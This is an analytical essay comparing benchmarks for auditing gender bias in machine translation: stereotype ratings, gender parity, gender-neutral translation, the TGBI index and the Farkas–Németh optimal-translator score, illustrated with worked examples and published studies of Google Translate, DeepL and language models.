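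The experiment covers only women and men. *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025) compared gender-fair editing of machine translations with translating from scratch. As its title indicates, editing was faster but no less demanding.

### Whether matching expectations is fair

A translation that matches readers' gender stereotypes will often be easier to read, because people have trouble with a sentence that contradicts the gender they imagined. This may help someone who only wants the gist of an article.

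It's less clear that matching expectations reduces corrections, because the corrections needed depend on who the text is about. If the Hungarian public saw statisticians as masculine, a system that matched this perception would use the wrong pronoun for most Hungarian statisticians, since most are women.

Even when perceptions are accurate, a system that needs fewer corrections overall can serve some people worse. Suppose a system translates 100 biographies of nurses, 90 of them women, and the source never states their gender. If it always uses the feminine, ten translations need correcting, all of them about men. If it chooses the feminine or the masculine at random with equal probability, about 50 need correcting, but women's and men's biographies are equally likely to be wrong.

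A more basic objection is that this benchmark defines fairness by a stereotype. A system that made half of all carpenters feminine would count as badly biased under the Hungarian ratings, while one that made none feminine would count as almost perfect. If the public became more prejudiced, a system would have to produce more stereotyped translations to keep its score. Translations that spread a stereotype could also reinforce the ratings that auditors use to judge them.

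The ratings may also reflect assumptions about ability. Gygax and colleagues describe a study in which adolescents aged 12 to 17 said who would succeed in 15 occupations. Their answers followed the same pattern as adults' estimates of how many women and men do each job. If people so easily go from thinking that few women do a job to thinking that few would be good at it, a translation that matches the ratings could encourage both beliefs.

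Perception ratings are easier to defend as a way of detecting stereotypes than as a target for translations. Farkas and Németh found that Google Translate's pronouns were closer to the survey ratings than to occupational statistics. That result is favourable if public perception is the standard of fairness, but if the ratings record stereotypes, it suggests that the system has learned them. An auditor who uses such ratings has to decide beforehand whether to treat a close match as evidence of fairness or of bias.

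## Equal shares of women and men as the benchmark

An auditor can apply parity, an equal split between feminine and masculine forms, within each occupation or over the whole test set. Parity within each occupation means that half of the gendered forms for every job, such as nurse or engineer, are feminine. Parity over the whole test set only requires half of all gendered forms to be feminine.

A system with parity within each occupation also has it over the whole test set, because the overall share is a weighted average:

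overall feminine share = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here *f* is the feminine share for one occupation and *w* is that occupation's share of all the gendered translations. If every *f* is 50%, the overall feminine share is 50% whatever the weights. But many other combinations of *f* and *w* also average 50%, so parity over the whole test set doesn't guarantee parity within any occupation.

Parity also differs from matching women's share of the population or the workforce. Women are about half of the general population, so matching their share is nearly the same as parity, but that target would change if that share did. Women's share of the workforce can be much further from half. In Turkey it is 32%, so a system that matched it would be 18 percentage points short of parity.

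### Reasons for choosing half

Farkas and Németh credit the 50:50 benchmark to Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*. That paper tested English translations of Korean sentences like "he/she is a doctor". Because the sentences gave almost no indication of gender, Cho and colleagues recommended that the translations contain each gender as equally as possible, or use neutral pronouns if available. They described this as avoiding a hasty guess, but said that the final goal should be neutral wording instead of a "half-half guess".

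The argument for equal shares is that the source favours neither gender, so the translation shouldn't either. This can easily turn into a claim about probability, that because nobody knows whether the engineer in a sentence is a woman or a man, the two are equally likely. That claim applies what the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), such reasoning applies when there is no evidence or when the evidence is evenly balanced, and it's doubtful that anyone is ever completely without evidence, except in artificial examples.

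A person's job is evidence about their gender, so women and men aren't necessarily equally likely when a sentence gives only the job, as the Hungarian for "he/she is an engineer" does. If all we know about a person is that they are an aerospace engineer in the United States, the probability that they are a woman is about 7.8%.

The argument therefore needs a moral premise, such as that a translator shouldn't use people's jobs to guess their gender. Basu (2020), in *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, discusses a similar idea with a legal example. A bus sideswipes a car at night, and the car's driver can't see the bus's colour. One company runs 80% of the town's buses, all blue, and another runs the rest, all green. A civil court only has to decide what is more likely than not, but it won't hold the blue company liable on the 80% figure alone, even though it might accept a less reliable eyewitness.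 Basu thinks fairness explains this.

Philosophers disagree about what to do when statistics support an unfair assumption. Basu describes Tamar Gendler's view that people face a tragic dilemma, because they must either neglect information or wrong someone. Pluralists hold that people have separate moral and evidential obligations, and that nothing determines which to follow. Basu holds that moral considerations can change how people should respond to the evidence, so the conflict is only apparent.

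None of these views implies that the share should be 50%. A court that rejects the 80% figure declines to blame the blue company, but it doesn't conclude that the bus was equally likely to be green. The equivalent in translation would be to decline to assign a gender, which supports gender-neutral translation more directly than it supports equal shares.

Parity needs a further premise for cases where the system has to choose a gender, such as that women and men in the same job should have the same risk of being misgendered. As with the nurses' biographies, choosing at random would share the risk equally but cause more errors. It would misgender about half of American aerospace engineers, whereas always using the masculine would misgender only the 7.8% who are women. That is a large increase in errors, but someone could reasonably accept it if they think women shouldn't bear them all.

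A separate argument for equal shares, which doesn't depend on anyone's probable gender, is that readers should encounter women and men equally often. Supporters think this matters in itself or might change what readers believe about who can do a job. This is a reason not to limit women's visibility to their current share of an occupation, but it's less clear why the limit should be half. If other texts mention mostly men, a translator would have to use feminine forms more than half the time for readers to see equal numbers overall.

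Parity is also practical because it requires no labour data. An auditor doesn't have to choose a country or year, or match job titles to official categories. It also works for descriptions that governments don't count. Cho and colleagues tested 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions, such as "kind", and could compare all of them with an even split.

### How a segregated system can pass

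Suppose a test set has equal numbers of sentences about nurses and engineers, and an auditor gives it to three imaginary systems that always choose a gender:

| System | Feminine forms for nurses | Feminine forms for engineers | Feminine forms overall | Average distance from parity within each occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40 points |
| B | 80% | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
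| C | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

As in the earlier example with doctors and nurses, System C has perfect parity over the whole test set even though it gives each occupation only one gender. Its result also depends on which sentences the auditor chooses. If the test set had two sentences about engineers for every one about nurses, the feminine share would fall to 33% without any change to the system. For any system that behaves this way, the overall feminine share is just the proportion of test sentences about occupations it translates as feminine.

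Cho and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias, which helps to explain the difference between A and B. "VBias", or frequency bias, comes from the larger number of masculine words in the training text and pushes all occupations towards "he". "SBias" comes from social prejudice about particular words and pushes nurses towards "she" and engineers towards "he".

System A has only frequency bias, since it treats both jobs the same. System B uses four times as many feminine forms, but all of them are for nurses. Its stereotype about nurses offsets the masculine default and brings the total closer to half. A higher feminine share can therefore reflect more stereotyping. The average distance from parity within each occupation doesn't reveal this either, because it is 40 points for both systems. The auditor also has to look at the gap in feminine share between occupations, which is zero for A and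 80 points for B.

Cho and colleagues found something similar in three real systems in 2019. In 2,940 translations about occupations, Google Translate used feminine forms 6.9% of the time, compared with 5.0% for Naver Papago and 1.5% for Kakao Translator, two Korean services. All three were far from parity. Google was the closest, but its choices followed stereotypes, with feminine forms for jobs like fashion designer and hairdresser and masculine ones for engineers, technicians and professors. Papago used feminine forms for many researchers and engineers, and masculine ones for cooking jobs. Cho and colleagues suspected that Papago's developers had adjusted it to reduce bias. They had to read the translations to find these patterns, because the totals alone would make Google look less biased than Papago.

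The share of feminine translations also depended heavily on the wording of the Korean sentences. Google used feminine forms in 20% of translations when the subject was *kyay*, an informal pronoun for someone of the speaker's age or younger. It used no feminine forms in the 2,118 sentences whose subject was *ku salam*, a more formal expression meaning "the person". An auditor could therefore raise the overall feminine share by including more sentences with *kyay*.

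Cho and colleagues also warn that a deterministic system can look balanced or unbalanced depending on how the auditor divides the sentences. If System C translated formal and informal sentences about both jobs, half the forms in each style would be feminine. Dividing the same translations by occupation would show that one job is always feminine and the other always masculine. It's therefore safest to report the feminine share for every occupation, even when the benchmark is parity over the whole test set.

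### Fixed and random choices

A deterministic system always translates the same sentence about a doctor the same way, so its feminine share for that sentence is either 0% or 100%, which is always 50 points from parity. Comparing the system with Farkas and Németh's optimal translator doesn't solve this, because "she" and "he" are equally bad fixed choices under parity, whereas "she" is the better one when the benchmark is an occupation's actual share of women and that share is 60%. The comparison would therefore find no bias in any fixed choice, including "he" for every job.

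Using several different sentences helps only a little. A deterministic system could use "she" in half of them, but the choice would have to depend on details of the wording that have nothing to do with the doctor's gender, such as a capital letter or an adjective.

A developer could instead randomly assign each job title a permanent gender, making half of them feminine and half masculine. This would give approximate parity over a varied test set without following stereotypes, and the translations would be consistent. But each occupation would still have only one gender, so if "plumber" were feminine, the system would translate every plumber of unknown gender as a woman.

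The system could achieve parity within each occupation by choosing the gender at random every time. Cho and colleagues hoped translation systems would eventually give random or neutral answers to ambiguous sentences.

The sampling that chat models normally use wouldn't be enough, because it follows the model's probabilities, which may strongly favour "he". The developer would have to make the two probabilities equal or choose the gender in a separate step.

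Random choice also causes problems in longer documents. Suppose an email has five ambiguous sentences about the same doctor, and the system randomly chooses a gender for each one. The chance that all five agree is 1 in 16 (2 × ½⁵), so the translation will usually switch the doctor's gender partway through. A better system would choose once per person, but it would have to work out which sentences are about the same person.

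It would also have to detect when the text does indicate gender, perhaps several sentences later. Cho and colleagues gave Google Translate a Korean sentence about someone having a period, and it produced "He's on a period." A random choice there would be wrong half the time. Even a system that handled all of this could give the doctor a different gender if someone translated the email again. That might not matter in a casual message, but it would be confusing in two versions of a contract or a medical report.

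### Whether portrayals change beliefs

The argument from visibility is stronger if portrayals affect what people believe about jobs. Most of the relevant experiments used pictures. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked Americans to estimate the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image search results in which they had altered the share of women, and immediately asked for new estimates.

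The new estimates shifted slightly towards the share of women in the pictures. Kay and colleagues summarise the effect as about 7%, meaning that in their model, estimates are seven percentage points higher when people see only women than when they see none. For aerospace engineers, increasing the share of women in the results from 7.8% to 50% would raise people's estimates by about three points. People's earlier estimates had a much larger influence on their new ones, and the experiment didn't test whether the change lasted.

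A follow-up, *An Image of Society* (2021), found little improvement in image search. For an occupation with 50% women, about 42% of the people pictured were women, compared with 45% in the earlier study. The researchers also showed people results with different proportions of women and people of colour, and studied their impressions of occupations and sense of belonging in them. These proportions affected people's experience of the results.

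Pictures seem to matter more when people know nothing about a job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) chose four unfamiliar occupations, including peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). They gave 130 Americans sets of pictures showing either 90% men or equal numbers of women and men in these jobs. After seeing the mostly male pictures, participants said a woman was more likely to do the job in 31% of cases, compared with 58% after seeing the balanced ones. They were also more likely to choose a woman over a man for the job after seeing the balanced pictures.

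This result is encouraging for parity, because the balanced pictures changed people's assumptions, while the mostly male ones left them roughly unchanged. But participants had to answer "man" or "woman", so a small change in belief could reverse an answer. The hiring decisions were also hypothetical, and most users of a translation service will be more familiar with doctors and nurses than with perukers.

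Text may have a weaker effect than images. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had 423 Americans search for pictures of occupations, written descriptions of them, or unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Those who had searched for pictures gave more strongly gendered ratings, by an average of 0.06. The ratings of those who had searched for descriptions hardly differed from those of people who had searched for unrelated things.

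Pronouns may still have an effect. The written descriptions came from Google News and were much less gendered than the pictures, since a writer can describe a doctor without mentioning gender. A translation that says "he is a doctor" is more like the gendered descriptions. Participants who had found gendered descriptions gave ratings with an average strength of 0.35, compared with 0.41 for those with gendered pictures. But they had chosen the descriptions themselves, so their existing beliefs may have influenced the choice.

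The French experiment in *How Fair is Gender-Fair Language?* is closer to translation because it varied the wording of a text. People read about a professional gathering and estimated how many women and men were there. Their estimates for women were higher when the text used gender-fair forms instead of the masculine. Storme (2026), in *Experimental investigations around gender-fair language*, gives *musiciens et musiciennes* (male and female musicians) as an example of a gender-fair form.

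For stereotypically male jobs, the gender-fair forms raised the estimated share of women above what people normally believe it to be. That is a drawback if readers should come away with accurate beliefs, but possibly an advantage if the goal is to weaken the stereotype. The experiment asked about the people at one gathering, so a reader might picture more women there without changing their mind about the profession as a whole.

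None of these experiments used machine translations, so an effect on readers' beliefs about occupations is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A page of search results shows many workers at once, while a translated email may mention only one. But people may read many translations, and Kay and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could have a larger effect than a single session. Their experiment didn't test this suggestion, which they base on cultivation theory, a theory developed to explain how television affects viewers' beliefs.

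## Gender-neutral translation as the benchmark

With gender-neutral translation as the benchmark, a translation shouldn't specify a gender unless the source does. "He is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" both add a gender that the Hungarian "ő egy orvos" doesn't specify. An auditor who chooses parity, occupational statistics or perception ratings instead accepts that translations will specify a gender, and checks how often they specify each one.

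The gender-neutral benchmark lets an auditor judge a single translation. When the source doesn't specify a doctor's gender, a translation that makes the doctor male departs from neutrality, even if the system makes other doctors female. A single translation can't show a departure from parity. Like parity, the neutral benchmark requires no labour figures or surveys. However, a strict version can't distinguish a system that always writes "he" from one that writes "he" and "she" equally often, because both add a gender every time.

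*Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) takes two conditions for gender-neutral translation from earlier work. The translation should stay neutral if the source leaves gender open, and use gendered words if the source makes the gender known. A system that turned "the doctor saw her patients" into a sentence about a doctor of unspecified gender would fail the second condition.

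### Neutral wording in different languages

Neutral wording is fairly easy in English, which has singular "they", "the person", and nouns such as "sibling" and "server". *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) automated the change. It used rules to turn gendered English into neutral English, then trained a translation model on the resulting sentence pairs. The model did better than the rules. The main drawback in English is that "they are tired" could refer to one person or several.

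French, Spanish, Italian and German require more rewriting because of their grammatical gender. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, print neutral versions, written by professional translators, of a sentence from the European Parliament that begins "Pensioners are in favour of":

| Language | Usual translation of "pensioners" | Neutral version | Literal meaning |
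|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | I pensionati | Le persone pensionate | pensioned people |
| Spanish | Los pensionistas | Hay pensionistas que | there are pensioners who |
| German | Die Rentner | Die Menschen in Rente | people in retirement |

The Italian and German versions are only a word or two longer. The Italian *persone* counts as neutral for the same reason as the French *personne*. The Spanish version avoids the masculine article but changes the claim, since "there are pensioners who are in favour" would be true even if most pensioners were against. In another Spanish example, a commissioner becomes *la representación de la Comisión*, which sounds like a delegation.

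Collective nouns can be shorter than the words they replace, as when French uses *la police* instead of *les policiers* ("the police officers"). *GeNRe* (2025) describes a French rewriting system based on a dictionary that pairs collective nouns with the words for their members. Its developers expect the method to work for Spanish too. However, a collective noun can't replace a word for one person, such as a doctor.

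Gender-neutral translation sometimes has almost no drawbacks. For example, a Spanish translator can translate the English adjective "fit" as *fuerte* ("strong") or *en forma* ("in shape"), which are the same for women and men.

Writers have also invented new forms. *Building Bridges* (Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher, 2024) describes the options in German, where a counsellor is *Berater* if male and *Beraterin* if female. *Beratende*, roughly "one who counsels", is neutral and uses existing grammar. *Berater\*in* combines the masculine and feminine forms, with a star intended to include everyone else. More radical proposals replace the gendered endings, so that "the reader" becomes *dix Lesx* or *dens Lesens*. French has a raised dot that works like the star, and some Italian writers use the letter *ə*.

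There is rarely one correct neutral translation. When three translators neutralised the same 200 sentences for Savoldi and colleagues, they chose identical wording in only 9% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish and 15% in Greek. An auditor therefore can't just compare a system's output word for word with a reference translation.

### The translation gender bias index

Cho and colleagues built a score around the neutral ideal, the translation gender bias index (TGBI). For a set of translated sentences, let *p_w* be the share translated as female, *p_m* the share translated as male and *p_n* the neutral share, so that the three add up to 1. The score for the set is

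P = √(p_w × p_m + p_n)

and the TGBI is the average of P over several sets, each with equal weight.

Suppose a system uses "she" in 20% of its translations, "he" in 70% and "the person" in 10%. The product of the gendered shares is 0.14, and adding the neutral share gives 0.24. P is the square root of that sum, about 0.49. P is 1 when every translation is neutral, 0 when every translation has the same gender, and √0.25, or 0.5, when the translations are split evenly between the two genders and none are neutral.

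For any fixed share of neutral translations, p_n, the score is highest when the rest are split equally between "she" and "he". The formula then simplifies to (1 + p_n)/2, so the highest possible score rises linearly from 0.5 when no translations are neutral to 1 when all are.

Cho and colleagues used the square root to soften the penalty for gendered output, because most systems produced gendered pronouns. The square root also makes the score very sensitive near zero. A system that always uses "he" scores 0, while one that uses "she" in 1% of sentences and "he" in the rest scores 0.10. Oddly, a system with 75% "he", 25% neutral forms and no "she" scores 0.5, the same as one with half "he" and half "she".

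Cho and colleagues, whom Farkas and Németh credit with the 50:50 benchmark, call gender-neutral wording such as "the person is" optimal. An even split gets only half of the maximum score under their formula. They also say they aren't claiming that gendered content in training text should be evenly split.

Their results from 2019 are now mainly of historical interest. They sorted 4,236 Korean sentences by formality, by politeness and by topic, which produced seven overlapping sets, and translated them into English with three commercial systems:

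| Set | Google Translate | Naver Papago | Kakao Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 0.4018 | 0.3936 | 0.1750 |
| Formal | 0.0574 | 0.0485 | 0.0217 |
| Impolite | 0.3115 | 0.3582 | 0.1257 |
| Polite | 0.2964 | 0.2724 | 0.1256 |
| Negative descriptions | 0.3477 | 0.1870 | 0.1311 |
| Positive descriptions | 0.4281 | 0.2691 | 0.1259 |
| Occupations | 0.2547 | 0.2209 | 0.1241 |
| TGBI | 0.2992 | 0.2499 | 0.1184 |

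The shares in the paper imply that Google produced only about seven neutral translations out of 4,236, so its lead came almost entirely from using "she" more often than the other two systems. Its feminine forms tended to follow stereotypes, so it scored higher partly because it stereotyped. The index also counts any output without a gendered word as neutral, even a garbled translation that leaves the person out.

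Papago's figures are also inconsistent. Every sentence belongs to one formality set, one politeness set and one topic set, so the overall share of feminine translations should be the same whichever way the sentences are sorted. The shares match for Google and Kakao, but Papago's is 9.7% by formality, 11.6% by politeness and 5.0% by topic. The service may have changed between runs, or the paper may contain an error. Either way, Papago's 0.2499 is less reliable than the other two scores.

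The target language also affects whether a translation stays neutral. In a small trial of Korean-to-Japanese translation, Cho and colleagues found that gender-neutral pronouns mostly remained so.

### How often current systems stay neutral

A high share of neutral forms can result from the target language's vocabulary. Many Spanish adjectives have the same form for men and women, so a system will often produce neutral forms by default. Dawkins and colleagues found that 39% of the adjectives in their Spanish translations were neutral even when the English made the person's gender clear, compared with 19% in Czech and Icelandic.

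They therefore measured how much the neutral share changes when the source becomes ambiguous. Their test set pairs nearly identical English sentences. In "'You're stubborn,' I said to him", the stubborn person is a man, while in "'I'm stubborn,' I said to him", the person could be of any gender. A system that responds to ambiguity should use neutral adjectives more often when translating sentences like the second.

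None of the 21 systems tested, all from a 2024 translation competition, used substantially more gender-neutral forms. For sentences with "I" and "you", the neutral share changed by no more than three percentage points in any language. Most systems used more masculine forms instead.

A few systems did produce more neutral forms when the source sentence used singular "they", which makes the ambiguity more obvious. Claude 3.5 went from 22% neutral forms to 40% in Icelandic, and four other results in Icelandic or Czech rose by seven or eight points. There was no such effect in Spanish. Only 176 ambiguous sentences used "they", so a rise of eight points is about 14 sentences. Claude's extra forms were mostly words with an optional ending in brackets to cover the masculine and the feminine, which Dawkins and colleagues don't consider fully neutral.

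Another of their results may help explain the failures. When they added an adverb with a gender stereotype, such as "gently" or "brusquely", Claude's masculine share in Czech ranged from 48% to 78%, but its neutral share stayed at 16% or 17%. The systems seem to choose an adjective first and then its gender, but a neutral translation would often require a different adjective.

Vocabulary also influences the results in German. Lardelli and colleagues had eight systems, including Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4, translate 115 English nouns for people. For singular nouns on their own, 93% to 96% of the translations were masculine and at most 2% were neutral or inclusive. In the plural, 4% to 8% were neutral.

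They then tested DeepL and GPT-3.5, which had produced the most non-masculine translations, on 433 passages from Wikipedia and the European Parliament. About 85% of the nouns were still masculine and about 15% were neutral. The neutral ones were mostly words like "travellers" and "relatives", for which German already has a common neutral plural, so the systems were probably using ordinary vocabulary instead of responding to the ambiguity.

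Savoldi and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise ambiguity when asked to. Their test set, mGeNTE, extends the English–Italian set GeNTE to Spanish, German and Greek. Half of the 1,500 sentences for each language give no indication of gender and half state it, so a system that neutralises everything can't do well. The sentences come from the European Parliament, where, as *GFG* (2024) notes, neutral language is most accepted. Many of the ambiguous sentences are about groups such as citizens and colleagues, so the results may not apply to an informal message about a single doctor.

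Five open models were prompted to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. They were good at labelling, with scores between 0.83 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also correctly translated the sentences that stated a gender. But they often labelled a sentence "neutral" and then gave it a gendered translation. For several models, the translation matched a neutral label less often than chance would predict.

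The labelling task may be easier than it looks. An analysis of Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the five models at neutral translation, suggested that it labelled text as neutral when it contained no words like "he" or "her". The label also influenced gendered translations about as much as neutral ones. Detailed guidelines and examples helped more, especially with the larger models.

GPT-4o judged whether the translations were neutral. It was right on 92% of 1,000 translations that people had also labelled (96% in Spanish, 89% in German and Greek). Earlier models were much worse. In Lardelli and colleagues' test, GPT-4 recognised only 3 of 26 neutral German translations. The prompts probably account for part of the improvement, since *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) found that models judged more accurately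 when they labelled each phrase before the whole sentence.

Instructions can also make models overuse neutral forms. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested four language models on English sentences with male, female and inclusive references. Because the prompt mentioned inclusive French forms, the models used them in every sentence until the researchers added a line telling them to use the ordinary masculine or feminine when a sentence didn't call for inclusive forms. With that line, all four did best on the male sentences and worst on the inclusive ones. An auditor who tested only ambiguous sentences would have rated the original prompt very highly.

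Without such instructions, systems still rarely produce neutral output in languages with grammatical gender. In the audit by Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, the systems kept the ambiguity in fewer than 15% of cases on average. Rescigno and colleagues found that TowerInstruct and an older dedicated system both defaulted to the masculine in Italian. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, though, and newer ones may follow neutral guidelines better.

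### Offering more than one translation

A system that shows "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" side by side doesn't add a gender to the source, because the user can see that both translations are possible. Cho and colleagues welcomed Google's 2018 feature as the first of this kind in a commercial service.

Features like Google's give one translation in which everyone is masculine and one in which everyone is feminine. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", this leaves out the two Spanish versions in which the secretary and the boss have different genders. In *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, Garg and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained a model to write a single Spanish sentence with the choices built in:

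[El secretario / La secretaria] estaba [enojado / enojada] con [el jefe / la jefa].

The model also links each choice to a person in the English text, so "angry" changes along with "secretary" and the user can't produce an ungrammatical mixture.

The model offered alternatives for 92% of the sentences that needed them in Spanish and 87% in French. Of the sentences for which it offered alternatives, 94% in Spanish and 87% in French needed them. General translation quality stayed the same in Spanish and fell slightly in French. The alternatives matched those in the human translations only about 60% to 67% of the time, but some of the mismatches may just be differences in wording.

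This method solves much of the software's scaling problem. The sentence about six people in a bar has 64 Greek translations but needs only six sets of choices, one for each person. The user still has to make six decisions and may not know the answers. Adding a neutral option for each person, as *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) proposes for English, would raise the number of possible translations from 64 to 729, but it would give users something to choose when they don't know a person's gender.

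Offering alternatives also requires someone to choose between them. Subtitles and automatically translated web pages usually have room for only one version, so Dawkins and colleagues argue that language models should ultimately be judged on a single translation.

In examples that Dawkins and colleagues published in 2025, Google Translate gave masculine and feminine variants in Spanish but only the masculine in Icelandic. ChatGPT and Claude 3.7 used the masculine when asked only to translate. They gave both masculine and feminine forms when told to consider gender, and used neutral wording only when reminded that gender isn't binary.

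Michal Měchura reports in the proceedings of GITT (2026), a workshop on gender-inclusive translation, that Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple all have features for changing the gender or the form of address in a translation. The DeepL and Amazon features control formality, so they don't help when a doctor's gender is ambiguous. Měchura's own tool, Fairslator, works with any translation system. It detects ambiguities, asks the user to resolve them and rewrites the translation. It currently covers translation from English into German, French, Czech and Irish.

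### Costs and who bears them

Cho and colleagues point out that neutral translation can lose information. In "To tell you one thing about her, she is a doctor", replacing every pronoun with a neutral one would remove the doctor's gender, which the speaker stated. This is a good objection to neutralising everything, which the benchmark doesn't require and test sets like mGeNTE penalise. A system that translates one sentence at a time will still miss clues to gender elsewhere in the text, and Savoldi and colleagues acknowledge that their test set doesn't cover such cases.

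Readability is a stronger objection. Dawkins and colleagues warn that forcing neutrality can make a translation less coherent and less faithful, and in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) report a trade-off between neutrality and preserving meaning when they chose training data. In the Spanish pensioners example, a translation that misstates the pensioners' opinions seems worse than one with a masculine article, especially if readers expect the masculine for mixed groups.

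If systems use neutral wording only when the source calls for it, people whose pronoun is "they" may get clumsier translations than people whose pronoun is "he" or "she". Using neutral wording for everybody would spread the awkwardness evenly, but it would discard genders that the source states. Dawkins and colleagues leave open which approach is better. Using easy neutral options such as *fuerte* wherever they exist would reduce the problem but not solve it.

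A translation can be neutral with ordinary words, so the benchmark doesn't require new forms such as *Berater\*in*, which some people object to. Savoldi and colleagues instructed their models to avoid both new endings and paired masculine and feminine forms. Lardelli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for gender-fair language, so the auditor has to decide in advance whether forms like *Berater\*in* count as neutral. A system could pass or fail depending on that decision.

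Neutral wording may also make women less visible. A reader of "the doctor is tired" may imagine a man, as most people did in the experiment with Finnish and Turkish pronouns. Defenders of neutral translation can reply that readers of the original would imagine the same thing, so the translation hasn't made women less visible. That reply is fair if the audit is about what the system adds, but it won't satisfy someone who chose parity because they want readers to encounter more women.

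The worry is more serious if a system neutralises feminine and masculine forms unequally. The earlier system produced 20% "she", 70% "he" and 10% neutral forms. If it replaced every "she" with "they" and kept every "he", its translations would no longer contain "she", but its TGBI score for the set would rise from 0.49 to 0.55. An auditor should therefore check which gendered forms the neutral ones have replaced.

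Neutral wording can also hide a stereotype. Dawkins and colleagues found that "thick" could become "dumb" for a man and "fat" for a woman, and "modest" could become "humble" or "covered". If the translated adjectives have the same form for both genders, counting gendered forms will not reveal the difference.

The strongest argument for gender-neutral translation as the benchmark is probably that it includes people who are neither women nor men. "They are a doctor" can be right for anyone, whereas an even split between "he" and "she" always gives a non-binary doctor the wrong pronoun. But leaving gender open isn't the same as representing non-binary people. Savoldi and colleagues distinguish neutral language, which avoids assumptions about anyone's gender, from direct non-binary language, which uses new words to make non-binary people visible.

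A study by Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem, also in the GITT proceedings, examined Dutch subtitles for Cal, a non-binary character in the television series *Sex Education* whose pronoun is "they". The human translators used a Dutch non-binary pronoun in 29 of 36 cases and avoided the pronoun in the other seven. A machine translation system used plural pronouns in 26 cases, as if Cal were several people. When 77 viewers each watched a clip with one of three sets of subtitles, the machine's pronouns were judged the least suitable.

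Cal's pronoun is "they", and a translation that avoids pronouns loses that information. In other sentences, "they" only means that the writer doesn't know or doesn't want to specify someone's gender. Auditors who use "they" to make test sentences ambiguous should distinguish the two uses, because wording that is right for a doctor of unknown gender can leave out what the source says about Cal.

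## Turning a benchmark into a score

An auditor who has chosen a benchmark still needs a formula to score systems against it. Different formulas can rank the same systems differently, even with the same benchmark.

An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of gender-ambiguous sentences about nurses, teachers, doctors and builders. Women are 90% of the nurses, 60% of the teachers, 45% of the doctors and 5% of the builders, which averages 50%. Five imaginary systems translate the sentences, with these shares of feminine forms:

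| System | Nurse | Teacher | Doctor | Builder | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority gender | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Workforce sampling | 90% | 60% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always neutral | – | – | – | – | – |

The majority system always uses the gender of most workers in the job. The workforce sampler picks a gender at random, in proportion to each gender's share of the job's workforce. Both systems, like the coin-flip system, have parity over the whole test set, although the three treat the four jobs very differently.

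### Comparing a system with the best fixed choice

Farkas and Németh designed their score for deterministic systems, which can't match a workforce that is 60% women by using "she" 60% of the time. "She" leaves out the 40% who are men, which Farkas and Németh count as 40 error points, and "he" leaves out the 60% who are women. The smallest error a deterministic system can make is therefore 40. They call this the optimal error, E_o, and compare it with the system's actual error, E_t:

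B = (E_t − E_o) / E_o

A system that uses "she" has an error of 40, so B is 0. With "he", B is (60 − 40)/40, or 0.5. For Hungary's statisticians (73% women), Google Translate's "he" gives a B of (73 − 27)/27, or about 1.7. Farkas and Németh call a score of 0.5 "50% more biased" than the optimal translator. "50% more error" would be more accurate, since their optimal translator has no bias by definition.

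The score rises very steeply as an occupation approaches a single gender. If *m* is the majority's share of the workers and the system chooses the minority gender, the formula becomes

B = (2m − 1) / (1 − m)

This gives 0.5 when the majority is 60%, 2 when it is 75%, 8 when it is 90% and 98 when it is 99%. Between the last two cases, the system's error grows by only a tenth, from 90 points to 99, but the score becomes about twelve times as large. If everyone in the occupation has the same gender, E_o is zero and B is undefined.

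A few extreme occupations can therefore dominate an average. The biased scores in the Hungarian comparison had a median of 1.01 and a maximum of 173.44, which would correspond to a job where 99.4% of the workers are of one gender. The building industry had the highest average of any sector because of bias against men, even though most of Google Translate's wrong pronouns were "he".

In the four-occupation example, the always-masculine system has a B of 8 for nurses, 0.5 for teachers and 0 for doctors and builders. The mean is 2.125, and nurses account for 94% of it. An auditor could reduce this effect by reporting E_t − E_o without dividing, which would give 80 points for nurses and 20 for teachers.

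The majority system has a B of 0 for every occupation, but its translations contain no male nurses and no female doctors, although 45% of the doctors are women. Its average error is 25 points, none of which counts towards B, because no deterministic system could do better. This makes B fair for comparing two deterministic systems but less fair for judging what readers receive, because the developer chose to give them a single fixed translation. In the 2022 journal version of the study, Farkas and Németh call the optimal translator "real-world oriented" instead, which is a better name because the system can leave out nearly half of an occupation.

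They also apply the formula to their survey ratings instead of workforce shares. The result is harder to interpret because the ratings aren't shares of people whom a pronoun could leave out.

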